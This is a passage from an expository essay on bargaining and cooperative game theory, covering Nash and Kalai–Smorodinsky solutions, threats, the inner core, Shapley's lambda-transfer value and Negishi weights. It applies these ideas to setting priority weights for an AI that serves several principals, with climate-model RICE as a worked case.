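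Alice gets less than half the cake under every rule in the table. Kıbrıs uses the same numbers for a candidate country negotiating a tariff with the European Union, and attributes the country's weak result to its risk aversion. Nash's rule would have split the cake evenly if both sides had valued each extra bit of cake equally. Alice could therefore gain by pretending to be less risk-averse than she is. If the robot believes that she values each extra bit equally, she gets half the cake, which raises her true utility from 0.577 to 0.707. Scaling up all her reported utilities by the same factor would gain her nothing.

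### Do threats buy weight?

Bob's fallback of 0.3 might be a small cake he can bake for himself. This fallback raises his Nash weight from 0.46 to 0.51 and reduces Alice's portion by about a tenth of the shared cake. *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* (2015) describes this as compensation for a player with a large fallback.

A threat has much the same effect. Suppose Bob has no cake of his own but will damage Alice's kitchen if the talks fail, which lowers her disagreement utility to −0.2. The Nash solution moves to (0.515, 0.735), with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, so Alice gives up cake because of the threat even though Bob never carries it out.

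Nash's 1950 paper excludes such cases by assuming that neither side can affect the other without consent. Later theories let the parties choose their threats first and then bargain from the outcome those threats would produce. Kalai and Kalai report in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* that all the major versions give the same result for two fully informed players who can transfer utility between them, as they roughly can with money. This agreement makes the effect of threats easier to calculate but doesn't make threats a more acceptable basis for weights.

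An AI with such weights would reward principals for being able to do harm. It would also give them a reason to improve their fallbacks before bargaining. For two states, that could mean building rival systems, the race that a shared system was supposed to prevent.

The usual reply is that people will reject an agreement that doesn't beat their fallback. If Bob's own cake were worth 0.8 to him, he would turn down the 0.75 that equal weights offer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives a similar example, in which two players each get 0 without a compromise. Rescaling their utilities to have the same variance and then maximizing the sum gives one player 3 and the other −1. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that economists do not usually count maximizing the sum as a bargaining solution, because it can leave someone worse off than they would be without an agreement.

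This reply justifies a minimum for each principal, but not the full effect of fallbacks on the weights. Even with a fallback of 0.3, Bob would have accepted the original Nash outcome, which gave him 0.667. To explain why he gets 0.767 instead, we need a theory of how people bargain. In one model, by Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, the parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse. Someone with a good fallback has less to lose from a collapse and can hold out for more. As the risk shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

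That model predicts what Bob can extract, not what he should get. Principals could instead agree on weights in another way and require only that everyone does at least as well as their fallback, measured without threats of harm, but a state with a strong threat would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

### Unequal bargaining power

Without the symmetry condition, Nash's other axioms allow a whole family of rules. Each maximizes

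$$(U_A - d_A)^{p_A}(U_B - d_B)^{p_B},$$

where the exponents add up to 1 and stand for bargaining power. The weights are then proportional to $p_A/g_A$ and $p_B/g_B$. If Alice has an exponent of two thirds on the curved frontier, with both fallbacks at zero, she gets half the cake, the utilities are (0.707, 0.5), and the weights are 0.59 and 0.41.

Every efficient outcome that benefits both sides can be produced by some pair of exponents. Even the equal-weights outcome corresponds to exponents of 0.4 and 0.6. The principals therefore need a separate reason for choosing particular exponents, or they will argue about exponents instead of weights. Patience is one possible reason, because a more impatient party has a weaker position in Rubinstein's model.

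Unequal exponents can also reflect how many people share the same utility. Kalai (1977), in *Non-Symmetric Nash Solutions for Replications of 2-Person Bargaining*, linked them to bargaining problems with duplicated players. If Alice has a twin with the same utility, her gain appears twice in the Nash product, which has the same effect as giving it an exponent of two thirds. Adding the twin doesn't change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which stays at (0.618, 0.618).

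*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* counts it against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution that two people with a shared goal get no more than one would. This objection seems right for twins who share a goal. But if a firm registers two subsidiaries as separate principals, it seems better to ignore the duplicate. Anyone using Nash's rule would have to settle who counts as a separate principal before the bargaining starts.

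### Three or more principals

Nash's rule extends easily to larger groups, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not. Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* gives an example that can be applied to three principals, Alice, Bob and Carol. One policy gives them utilities of (0, 1, 1) and another gives (1, 0, 1). The AI can mix the two policies or do nothing, which gives everyone 0. Each principal's highest possible utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires equal gains. But Carol's gain is always the sum of the other two, so the gains can be equal only if all are zero. The rule therefore requires the AI to do nothing, although a coin toss between the policies would give expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5, 1). Doing nothing does not maximize any weighted sum of the utilities unless all the weights are zero.

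Letting the AI throw away some of Carol's utility only partly fixes this. The rule then picks (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which maximizes a weighted sum only if Carol's weight is zero. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) describes a three-person case with the same wasteful result.

Roth also proved that no other rule can combine efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity for three or more parties. Suppose the options expand to include every combination in which nobody gets more than 1 and the total is at most 2. This larger problem is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give everyone two thirds. Every efficient outcome in the smaller problem gave Carol 1, so she drops from 1 to two thirds even though the options have grown and everyone's best attainable utility is unchanged. *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (2015) shows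 that efficiency and monotonicity conflict even without symmetry.

In *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, Imai (1983) repaired the rule by requiring monotonicity only between comparable problems. The revised rule makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In Roth's example, it chooses (0.5, 0.5, 1). Nash's rule chooses the same point, with weights of 0.4 each for Alice and Bob and 0.2 for Carol.

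Both rules assume that the only alternative to unanimous agreement is no agreement. Neither accounts for the possibility that Alice and Carol might be able to run a system without Bob. Lloyd Shapley's lambda-transfer value does, and *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* notes that he constructed it to coincide with Nash's solution when there are two parties.

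## Weights that no coalition of principals would reject

If two principals can leave out a third and build their own system, the choice of weights has to account for what each pair could do. Suppose Alice and Bob can build a machine together that gives each of them a utility of 0.5. Either of them could instead build one with Carol, but Carol would get 0.8 and her partner only 0.2. Anyone acting alone gets 0. A machine that serves all three can do whatever any pair's machine would do, which leaves the third person with 0, or it can choose among these options by lottery. In the general version, Carol's partner gets $p$ and Carol gets $1-p$, for some $p$ between 0 and one half. *Values for Games without Sidepayments* (Roth, 1980) used examples of this kind to begin the debate from which this game comes.

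If the three could transfer utility to one another, a single number would describe what each pair could achieve. Alice and Carol, for example, would have a total of 1 to share however they liked. Economists call this transferable utility. Without it, Carol cannot give Alice any of her 0.8, and describing what a coalition can achieve requires the whole set of utility combinations it can reach.

Priority weights turn the second kind of game into the first. Give each principal $i$ a weight $\lambda_i$, and let $V(S)$ be the set of utility combinations that coalition $S$ can reach by itself. The coalition's worth is the largest weighted sum in that set:

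$$v_\lambda(S) = \max_{u \in V(S)} \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i u_i.$$

For the whole group, this is the highest weighted sum the AI can reach. For a smaller coalition, it is the highest weighted sum the AI could reach with the same weights if it served only those members.

| Coalition | Utilities it can reach | Worth at weights (1, 1, 1) | Worth at weights (1, 1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
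| Alice and Bob | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice and Carol | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Bob and Carol | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.44 |
| All three | Any lottery over the pairs' options | 1 | 1 |

Serrano points out that the model assumes people outside a coalition cannot prevent it from getting what is in its set. This is reasonable for three people dividing a cake but doubtful for states, since a third state might interfere with a security system that two others build without it.

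### The inner core

An outcome $u$ is in the inner core if the whole group can reach it and there are positive weights for which

$$\sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i u_i \ge v_\lambda(S) \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

In other words, no coalition would gain by leaving even if its members could transfer utility among themselves at the rates given by the weights. *Transfer rate rules and core selections in NTU games* (Iehlé, 2004) calls the requirements very strong.

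Every outcome in the inner core is also in the core. If some coalition $S$ could give all its members more than they get at $u$, the coalition's weighted sum would be higher than $\sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i u_i$, because the weights are positive, and so higher than $v_\lambda(S)$. But $v_\lambda(S)$ is the highest weighted sum that $S$ can reach, so no such coalition exists. The whole group is also a coalition, so $u$ maximizes the weighted sum over everything the AI can do. The AI can therefore use the same weights to choose the outcome.

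In the example, the core contains only (0.5, 0.5, 0). No lottery gives Alice or Bob more than 0.5, and only the lottery that always serves that pair gives either of them 0.5. Under any other lottery, both get less and can do better by leaving together. Once they have 0.5 each, neither gains by leaving to join Carol for 0.2.

Now give Alice and Bob a weight of 1 each and Carol a weight of $w$. A pair that includes Carol is worth $0.2 + 0.8w$ on its own. Its members receive a weighted total of 0.5, all of it Alice's or Bob's. The outcome is therefore in the inner core if $0.2 + 0.8w \le 0.5$, which holds for any positive $w$ up to 0.375. At $w = 0.3$, for example, the pair is worth 0.44 on its own, less than the 0.5 it receives.

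The AI would serve Alice and Bob for any $w$ below 1. At 0.9, their option scores 1 and the others score 0.92. The policy is still in the core, but the weight of 0.9 no longer supports it in the stronger sense, because Alice and Carol could get 0.92 on their own and receive only 0.5 under the policy. The tighter limit on $w$ doesn't affect this decision, but it would matter if the principals also used the weights as rates for compensating one another.

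Carol ends up with a positive weight and a utility of 0. Alice and Bob have no reason to include her, so a rule based on the core doesn't protect her. Principals who think she deserves something need a different rule.

### The lambda-transfer value

Shapley proposed in 1953 that each player in a game with transferable utility should get their average marginal contribution. If the players join one at a time, each adds some amount to the worth of the group already there, and a player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Serrano treats the Shapley value as a standard of fair division, and the core as a prediction of what players will do when they are free to form any group.

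Shapley extended the idea to other games in 1969. Following Hart (1994), in *Value Equivalence Theorems*, we can find a lambda-transfer value in four steps:

1. Choose a set of weights.
2. Work out the worth $v_\lambda(S)$ of every coalition.
3. Calculate each principal's Shapley value $\varphi_i$ in the resulting game.
4. Check whether the AI can produce an outcome $u$ with $\lambda_i u_i = \varphi_i$ for everyone. If not, start again with other weights.

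If the last step succeeds, nobody has to transfer any utility, because everyone already has what the imaginary transfers would have given them.

At equal weights in Roth's game, every pair is worth 1 and so is the whole group. The person who joins second therefore adds 1, and the other two add nothing. Each person is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The AI can deliver these values by serving Alice and Bob with probability 7/12 and each of the other pairs with probability 5/24. The lambda-transfer value is thus (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and Alice and Bob would reject it because they can get 0.5 each by leaving.

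The weights (1, 1, 0.3), which support the core outcome, fail the fourth step. Carol adds 0.44 whenever she joins second, so her Shapley value is about 0.15, but the AI's policy gives her nothing.

A fixed-point argument shows that suitable weights generally exist. Any weights that add up to 1 determine the Shapley values and an outcome that maximizes the weighted sum. The Shapley values and the weighted utilities both add up to $v_\lambda(N)$, where $N$ is the whole group, so if one principal's weighted utility is below their Shapley value, somebody else's must be above it. An adjustment procedure raises the weights of those who are below, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 again. If the outcome changes continuously with the weights, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this procedure leaves at least one set of weights unchanged. At those weights, every principal's weighted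 utility equals their Shapley value. If the frontier has flat stretches, where one set of weights allows many outcomes, the argument requires Kakutani's version of the theorem.

A principal with zero weight has a weighted utility of 0 whatever the AI does, so the equation can hold however well or badly that principal fares. *The Shapley transfer value without zero weights* (1985) gives conditions under which at least one solution has only positive weights.

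The value's agreement with Nash's solution for two principals follows from the definition. With disagreement utilities $d_A$ and $d_B$, Alice's Shapley value is her weighted fallback plus half of the weighted surplus:

$$\lambda_A u_A = \lambda_A d_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v_\lambda(N) - \lambda_A d_A - \lambda_B d_B\right].$$

Bob's has the same form, so their weighted gains are equal, as they are under the Nash weights. The outcome also maximizes the weighted sum, so no alternative gives a larger total weighted gain. For a given total, two numbers have the largest product when they are equal, so the outcome maximizes the Nash product.

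The conflict with the core does not arise in every game. *The Shapley transfer value without zero weights* proves that a value with positive weights is in the core if the game is cardinal-convex, which means that

$$V(S) + V(T) \subset V(S \cup T) + V(S \cap T)$$

for all coalitions $S$ and $T$. Roughly, a newcomer must add at least as much to a large coalition as to a small one. Every weighted version of the game then has the same property, and in such games the Shapley value is always in the core. A shared AI that becomes more useful to its existing principals with each new one might fit this description. Roth's game is the reverse, since at equal weights Carol adds 1 to Alice alone and nothing to Alice and Bob together.

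### The dispute over Roth's game

Roth argued that the lambda-transfer value gives results in such games that rational players would not accept. In this game, the problem is that equal weights assign a worth of 1 to the coalition of Alice and Carol. Alice and Bob are also worth 1 together, so the calculation treats Carol as no less attractive a partner than Bob. That would be right if Carol could give Alice some of her 0.8. Hart describes the weights as the rates at which the whole group can efficiently trade one principal's utility for another's. The three-person machine can trade at those rates by changing its lottery, but Alice and Carol cannot do so on their own.

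The objection is strongest when $p$ is small. If $p$ were 0.01, Carol could offer a partner almost nothing, yet the lambda-transfer value would still give her a third, as it does for every $p$ between 0 and one half.

An equal split is easier to defend when $p$ is close to one half. Suppose Carol offers Alice 0.49. If Alice refuses and Bob then accepts the same offer, Alice gets nothing, so accepting is better for her on average if she thinks Bob is more than 2% likely to accept. Bob faces the same decision, so a little mistrust could break up their alliance. At $p = 0.2$, though, Alice would have to think Bob was more than 60% likely to accept, and the two could talk to each other first. *Solutions to Exercises in Game Theory Chapter 15*, which works through a game of this type, suggests that equal division may reflect the power of coalitions better than the core does. That seems plausible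 only if Alice and Bob find it hard to commit to each other.

Wayne Shafer published related examples in 1980, set in markets where people trade goods. In one, a person who starts with nothing still receives goods. This can happen because giving that person goods may raise a coalition's weighted total, which counts as a contribution by that person. Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, added that two people with identical preferences and possessions can fare very differently. They doubted that the weights are comparisons of utility at all. This is a reason not to present such weights for an AI's principals as a measure of whose interests matter more.

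Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-transferable Utility Value*, defended the value against Roth and Shafer, and he and Roth continued the argument in print the following year. He also gave it an axiomatic basis in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985). Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists six axioms:

1. Every game has at least one value.
2. Every value is Pareto-optimal.
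3. Changing the units of someone's utility changes their number in the value accordingly and nothing else.
4. If the same outcome is a value of two games, it is also a value of a coin toss between them, unless it is no longer Pareto-optimal there.
5. If the whole group loses some options but can still reach a value, that outcome remains a value.
6. If one unit of transferable utility requires the cooperation of every member of some coalition, and of nobody else, those members share it equally.

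The result depends heavily on the fourth axiom, which Aumann calls conditional additivity. None of the axioms involves weights, so someone could accept them without any view about comparing utilities. They also require the set of feasible outcomes to have a smooth boundary. Roth's triangle of lotteries has sharp corners, but rounding them slightly would meet the condition without moving the value from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

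None of the six axioms requires that a coalition have no reason to leave. They describe a fair division among people who will stay, so Alice can accept all six as principles of fairness and still prefer 0.5 to one third. The axioms also do not single out Shapley's value. *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (Hart, 1985) shows that formally identical axioms characterize an older rule by Harsanyi, provided that a solution specifies payoffs for every coalition as well as for the whole group.

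Harsanyi's rule is harder to compute than Shapley's, which Salamanca (2018) notes was introduced as a simplification of it. Under Harsanyi's rule, every coalition gives its members a dividend, equal for all of them in weighted units, and the final outcome must also maximize the weighted sum. At equal weights in Roth's game, Alice and Bob's coalition gives them 0.5 each. Alice and Carol's coalition can give them only 0.2 each, because Alice cannot get more than that, and the same goes for Bob and Carol. These dividends add up to 0.7 each for Alice and Bob and 0.4 for Carol, a total of 1.8. The whole group can reach only 1, so its dividend is about −0.27 for each member.

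Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen proposed a third rule, the consistent value. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) derived it from a bargaining procedure that also yields the Shapley value when utility is transferable, and Nash's solution when only unanimous agreement counts. In Roth's game with equal weights, the whole group is worth no more than any pair, so the consistent value is the average of the three pairs' outcomes, where the player left out of each pair gets 0.

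| Rule | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core and inner core | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Harsanyi's value | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
| Lambda-transfer value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Maschler–Owen value | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.533 |

Roth had made the same criticism of Harsanyi's rule. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated the rule's results for Roth's and Shafer's examples and found that the difficulties "disappear". In Roth's game, the rule's payoffs do depend on $p$ and approach (0.5, 0.5, 0) as $p$ falls to zero. But at $p = 0.2$, Alice and Bob would each still gain almost 0.07 by leaving. The Maschler–Owen value is further from the core than Shapley's, because Carol does well in two of the three pairs.

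Harsanyi himself doubted that another formula would help. In *Comments on Roth's Paper* (1980), he argued that cooperative solution concepts run into such difficulties generally and that it is better to model the bargaining directly. For an AI shared by states, that would mean asking who can approach whom, and whether two states can make a binding promise to each other before the third makes an offer. If Alice and Bob can do so, they are unlikely to accept any rule that gives them less than 0.5 each. The three values make more sense where an authority can stop participants from leaving, as a firm can with its departments.

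### When no weights satisfy every coalition

The inner core can be empty even if the core is not. Suppose each pair can build a machine that favours one of its members:

| Machine | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob's | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Bob and Carol's | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carol and Alice's | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| All three together | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The shared machine can also copy any pair's machine or use a lottery. The outcome (5, 5, 5) is in the core, because in every pair one member would drop from 5 to 2 by leaving. For it to be in the inner core, the weights would have to satisfy

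$$10\lambda_A + 2\lambda_B \le 5(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)$$

and the matching conditions for the other two pairs. Adding up all three gives $12(\lambda_A + \lambda_B + \lambda_C) \le 10(\lambda_A + \lambda_B + \lambda_C)$, which is impossible for positive weights.

No other outcome works either. Any other efficient outcome involves copying some pair's machine at least part of the time. A weighted-sum AI does so only if that pair alone is worth as much as all three principals together, which leaves nothing for the third. If the pair is Alice and Bob, then Carol has 0 and Bob has 2, so Bob and Carol would leave together.

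The AI can still choose (5, 5, 5) by using equal weights, which give it a total of 15 against 12 for each alternative. No particular pair would break away. But Roger Myerson described a threat from a mediator who picks a coalition at random. Suppose the mediator picks one of the three pairs with equal probability and asks its two members to leave without telling them who their partner is. Each expects 10 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 6, which is more than the 5 from staying, so both agree. The one who gets 2 will regret leaving. A rival developer looking for customers could act as the mediator if the principals had to commit before learning the details.

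Time-sharing explains why the shared machine is vulnerable. If every pair ran its own machine half the time, each principal would belong to two pairs and get $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$. In Serrano's definition, a game is balanced if the whole group can match every such arrangement, and any balanced game has a non-empty core. Iehlé credits Cheng-Zhong Qin with a similar result for the inner core, which requires that the group can do better than every such arrangement. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Roth's game fails it because time-sharing would give (0.35, 0.35, 0.8), a total of 1.5, while the group can reach only 1. For games that arise from markets, Qin (1993) proved in *A Conjecture of Shapley and Shubik on Competitive Outcomes in the Cores* that the inner core is exactly the set of competitive outcomes of some market that generates the game.

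Another cause is a dent in the set of outcomes a coalition can reach. In an exercise from *Solutions to Exercises in Game Theory Chapter 15*, three players can divide a total of 27/8 in any way. A pair can reach (5, 0) or (0, 5), but if it treats both members equally, it gets only (1, 1). Giving everyone 9/8 is in the core, because no pair can improve on it for both members. The group's frontier is flat, so only equal weights are possible, and at equal weights a pair is worth 5, more than the whole group. If the pair could toss a coin between (5, 0) and (0, 5), each member would expect 2.5 and both would leave. A coalition's worth is the same whether or not it can randomize, so weights can overstate the threat from a coalition that can't.

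The effect of an empty inner core on a weighted-sum AI depends on whether the AI itself can randomize. If it can, the supporting-line argument applies to every core outcome, so for each one there are weights that lead the AI to choose it, though the principals may need to specify how to break ties. The principals can then have a policy that no coalition would leave, but because the inner core is empty, they cannot also claim that the weights are exchange rates at which every coalition gets at least what it is worth.

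If the AI cannot randomize, it may be unable to choose a stable policy. In the earlier example of a cake that crumbles when cut, no weights made the robot choose (12, 12) over both (30, 0) and (0, 30). If Alice and Bob can each make something worth 5 on their own, (12, 12) is the only option that both would accept. Maximizing the weighted sum subject to a minimum of 5 for each principal would solve the problem, because the minimum rules out the other two options.

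## Negishi weights and objectives that reproduce market outcomes

If Alice and Bob own things that the other wants, they can trade without first agreeing on weights. An AI can reproduce the result of their trading by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best bundle they can afford at the going prices, and supply meets demand. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that such an equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. Each party's weight is the inverse of its marginal utility of income, the extra utility it would get from one more unit of money.

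Let $\mu_i$ be principal $i$'s marginal utility of income and $p_j$ the price of good $j$. In a market, each principal buys a good until the last unit gives as much utility per dollar as anything else would, so good $j$'s marginal utility to principal $i$ is $\mu_i p_j$. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities allocates each good so that the last unit adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it. With weights $\lambda_i = 1/\mu_i$, the market's allocation meets this condition, because the last unit of good $j$ adds $\lambda_i \mu_i p_j = p_j$ for every principal.

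With Negishi weights, an extra dollar adds the same amount to the weighted sum whoever receives it, so the AI has no reason to move money between principals. The units of utility don't matter, because rescaling someone's utility changes their weight by the inverse factor, as it does under Nash's rule.

### Finding the weights

The marginal utilities depend on prices, and the prices depend on the weights, so the formula cannot be applied directly. But for any weights at all, the AI's best allocation already satisfies most of the conditions for a market equilibrium. The only thing that can go wrong is that some principals receive more than they could afford and others less. This suggests a procedure:

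1. Guess the weights.
2. Find the allocation that maximizes the weighted sum. The price of each good is the amount by which one more unit would raise that sum.
3. At these prices, compare the value of what each principal receives with the value of what it owns.
4. Raise the weight of anyone who receives less than they own, lower the others, and go back to step 2.

Suppose Alice owns one unit of flour and Bob owns one unit of butter. For $x$ units of flour and $y$ of butter, Alice's utility is $0.7\ln x + 0.3\ln y$ and Bob's is $0.4\ln x + 0.6\ln y$. If Alice's weight is $a$ and Bob's is $1-a$, the price of flour is $0.7a + 0.4(1-a)$, or $0.4 + 0.3a$, which is also the value of what Alice owns. The value of what she receives is $a$. In the table, her weight in each new round is the value of her flour in the round before.

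| Round | Alice's weight | Her flour | Her butter | Value she receives | Value she owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.681 | 0.379 | 0.550 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 0.694 | 0.394 | 0.565 | 0.570 |
| Final | 0.571 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.571 |

The two values match when $a = 0.4 + 0.3a$, which gives weights of 4/7 for Alice and 3/7 for Bob. Alice keeps 0.7 of the flour and gets 0.4 of the butter. Flour costs 4/7 and butter 3/7, so the flour she gives up and the butter she gets are both worth about 0.17. With equal weights, she would start with goods worth 0.55 and end up with goods worth 0.50, so about 9% of her wealth would go to Bob.

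Negishi used a similar adjustment to prove that an equilibrium exists. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used in the argument for the lambda-transfer value, guarantees that some weights balance every budget. It doesn't guarantee that repeated guessing will find them or that they are unique.

The proof also assumes concave utilities and production without increasing returns. As *Yquilibrium* (2023) points out, the method fails if the set of achievable utilities is not convex. The set was also not convex in the crumbling cake example, where no weights made the robot choose an even split.

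With many principals and many goods, solving the full problem may take too long. *Computing large market equilibria using abstractions* (2019) shows that the equilibrium of a simplified market can come close to maximizing a weighted sum of buyers' utilities in the real one, if the simplification is accurate enough. Any large gains that the approximation misses would have gone to buyers with low weights. An AI that took this shortcut could therefore make its largest mistakes at the expense of the principals with the lowest weights.

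### Why no coalition gains by leaving

A market equilibrium is also stable against coalitions, and in the stronger sense that the inner core requires. Suppose principal $i$ owns goods $\omega_i$ and has utility $u_i^*$ in equilibrium. An extra dollar of spending adds one unit to that principal's weighted utility at first, and later dollars add no more than that. For any other bundle $x_i$, therefore,

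$$\lambda_i\left[u_i(x_i) - u_i^*\right] \le p\cdot x_i - p\cdot\omega_i.$$

If a coalition leaves and divides up its own goods, its members cannot consume more in total than they own, so the right-hand sides add up to zero or less. The coalition's weighted sum is therefore no higher than it was in equilibrium, which is the condition for the inner core.

*Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1975) gave a similar argument for markets in which traders can transfer utility as money. It also stated, without proof, that in markets without such money the competitive outcomes fill only an "inner core". Qin's theorem confirmed that this holds for some market that generates the game, but not that it holds for every such market.

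Principals who agree to accept "what the market would give us" still have to specify who owns what, because different markets can generate the same game and have different outcomes. Neither Alice nor Bob can bake anything alone, and their utilities fall without limit as either ingredient runs out, so the equal-weights division is also in the inner core. But it is not the market outcome when Alice owns the flour and Bob the butter. Qin also showed that for any point in the inner core of a market game, some market generates the game and has that point as its only equilibrium outcome. Brangewitz and Gamp (2011) extended this to any closed set of points in the inner core in *Competitive Outcomes and the Inner Core of NTU Market Games*.

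The goods need not be physical. In one construction that Brangewitz and Gamp describe, each participant starts with a unit of a personal good that is useful only in joint production. We can think of this good as the participant's cooperation. This looks like a natural model for principals who contribute only their willingness to take part in a shared AI.

But some groups have no market to imitate. In a market, everyone trading together can always match what smaller groups could achieve by dividing their time. For the three principals whose pairs could build lopsided machines, time-sharing between the pairs would beat anything all three could do together.

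### Equal incomes and Nash welfare

The principals could each take an equal share of every good and then trade, instead of starting from what they already own. Under certain conditions, the outcome maximizes Nash welfare, the product of their utilities.

Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, trace this result to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who proved it in 1959 for linear utilities. Eisenberg extended it two years later to concave utilities that are homogeneous of degree one, which means that doubling every good in a bundle doubles its utility. The disagreement point is the utility of having no goods, which is 0.

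The Nash weights are proportional to one over each principal's gain, which here equals its utility. The market weights are one over the marginal utility of income. With homogeneous utilities, a principal with twice the income buys twice as much of everything and gets twice the utility, so the marginal utility of income is utility divided by income. The market weight is therefore income divided by utility. If incomes are equal, the two sets of weights are proportional. If incomes are unequal, the market maximizes a version of the Nash product in which each principal's exponent is its income.

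Alice and Bob's preferences over flour and butter meet the conditions if we write their utilities as $x^{0.7}y^{0.3}$ and $x^{0.4}y^{0.6}$. The utilities in the earlier example are the logarithms of these, and maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms. The equal-weight allocation in the first row of the table is therefore what a market would produce if Alice and Bob each started with half the flour and half the butter. Whether Alice is subsidizing Bob in that allocation depends on whether the flour was rightfully hers.

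The conditions matter even in simple cases. In the bargaining example where Alice valued a share $x$ of the cake at $\sqrt{x}$ and Bob valued his share in proportion to its size, Nash's rule gave Alice a third. In an equal-income market, each would own half the cake and have nothing to trade it for, so Alice would get half. Her utility isn't homogeneous of degree one, because doubling her share raises it by only 41%. Nash's rule gives her less because of that curvature, while her utility affects the market outcome only through how she ranks bundles.

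Garg and colleagues also worked out how far apart the two outcomes can be. For any concave utilities, a market equilibrium reaches at least 69% of the highest possible Nash welfare, measured as a geometric mean. The Nash outcome gives every participant at least half of the most they could get in any market equilibrium if their utilities belong to a broad class, which includes any concave utility that is a sum of separate amounts for each good. Outside this class, some participants can get much less than half under Nash's rule.

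A factor of two is a large loss, but the Nash outcome has practical advantages. A computer can find it efficiently for any concave utilities. Finding a market equilibrium is probably intractable in general, even if each good has a constant value up to some cap. A market can also have several equilibria that treat the same person very differently, and the principals would have to choose among them.

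### Negishi weights in climate models

Several leading climate-economics models use Negishi weights, including RICE, which William Nordhaus and Zili Yang developed. RICE divides the world into 12 regions and calculates how much each should cut its emissions over several centuries.

An extra dollar adds more to a poor person's utility than to a rich person's, so a model that maximizes an unweighted sum will move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal. Modellers regarded transfers on that scale as politically unrealistic, so they used Negishi weights, under which transfers no longer increase the sum. Klaus Keller and colleagues added that without the weights, climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". The weights also lead to one carbon price for the whole world, which reduces emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

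Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objected that these models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions. In RICE's standard settings, a region with four times the consumption per person of another gets eight times the weight per person. Africa's weight in 2025 is about one-seventieth of the United States' weight, according to Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*.

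Stanton also found the models inconsistent, because they count a dollar as worth more to people today than to their richer descendants, but the weights cancel the same effect between rich and poor regions. She thought most readers would not know the weights were there, because modellers usually describe them in phrases such as "equalizing the shadow price of capital". Her suggested remedies included explaining the weights openly, publishing results with and without them, maximizing income instead of utility, and using models that don't maximize welfare at all.

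Nordhaus replies, in a passage Lang quotes, that the maximization is a way of simulating markets. He says that if the distribution of wealth is unacceptable, the exercise is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". This is a fair defence of the maximization as a forecast, but it does not justify calling the resulting carbon price optimal, which is how policymakers are likely to read it.

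Another defence of Negishi weights is that governments can deal with fairness separately, by transferring money. Lang answers that the efficient amount of emissions reduction depends on who has the money, because willingness to pay for it varies with income. The Negishi solution is therefore efficient only if governments don't make the transfers.

The claim that transfers are politically impossible does not justify the weights either. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on Stanton's article, argues that even if governments cannot redistribute income, they should still choose policies by giving equal weight to everyone's utility. This seems logically right to me, because a ban on transfers limits what a planner can do without settling how much each person should count.

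Lang follows this approach in RICE, keeping the weights equal and treating the ban on transfers as a constraint. The results below use a utility discount rate of 1.5% a year, and the prices are in 2022 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

| Objective | Carbon price in 2025 | Total emissions | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 | Baseline | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, one world price | $29 | 5% lower | 2.93°C |
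| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US) | 21% lower | 2.60°C |

With a single world price, changing the weights affects it much less than changing the discount rate does. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the Negishi price rises to about $100 and the equal-weights price to $121. The weights have a larger effect when prices can differ between regions, because the planner can then put most of the cost on people who will barely notice it.

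In Lang's two-region theory, equal weights lead to a higher price than Negishi weights do only if the poorer region would itself choose a higher world price than the richer one. In RICE, Africa would choose $64, the United States $30 and Russia $7. Africa has the largest climate damages relative to its economy and the fastest population growth, and leaving it out of the equal-weights sum brings the price almost exactly back to the Negishi level. Under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights average the regions' preferred prices by wealth, while equal weights average them approximately by population. The figures come from a single model that ignores inequality within each region, so the mechanism is more reliable than the exact percentages.

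### Market weights for a shared AI

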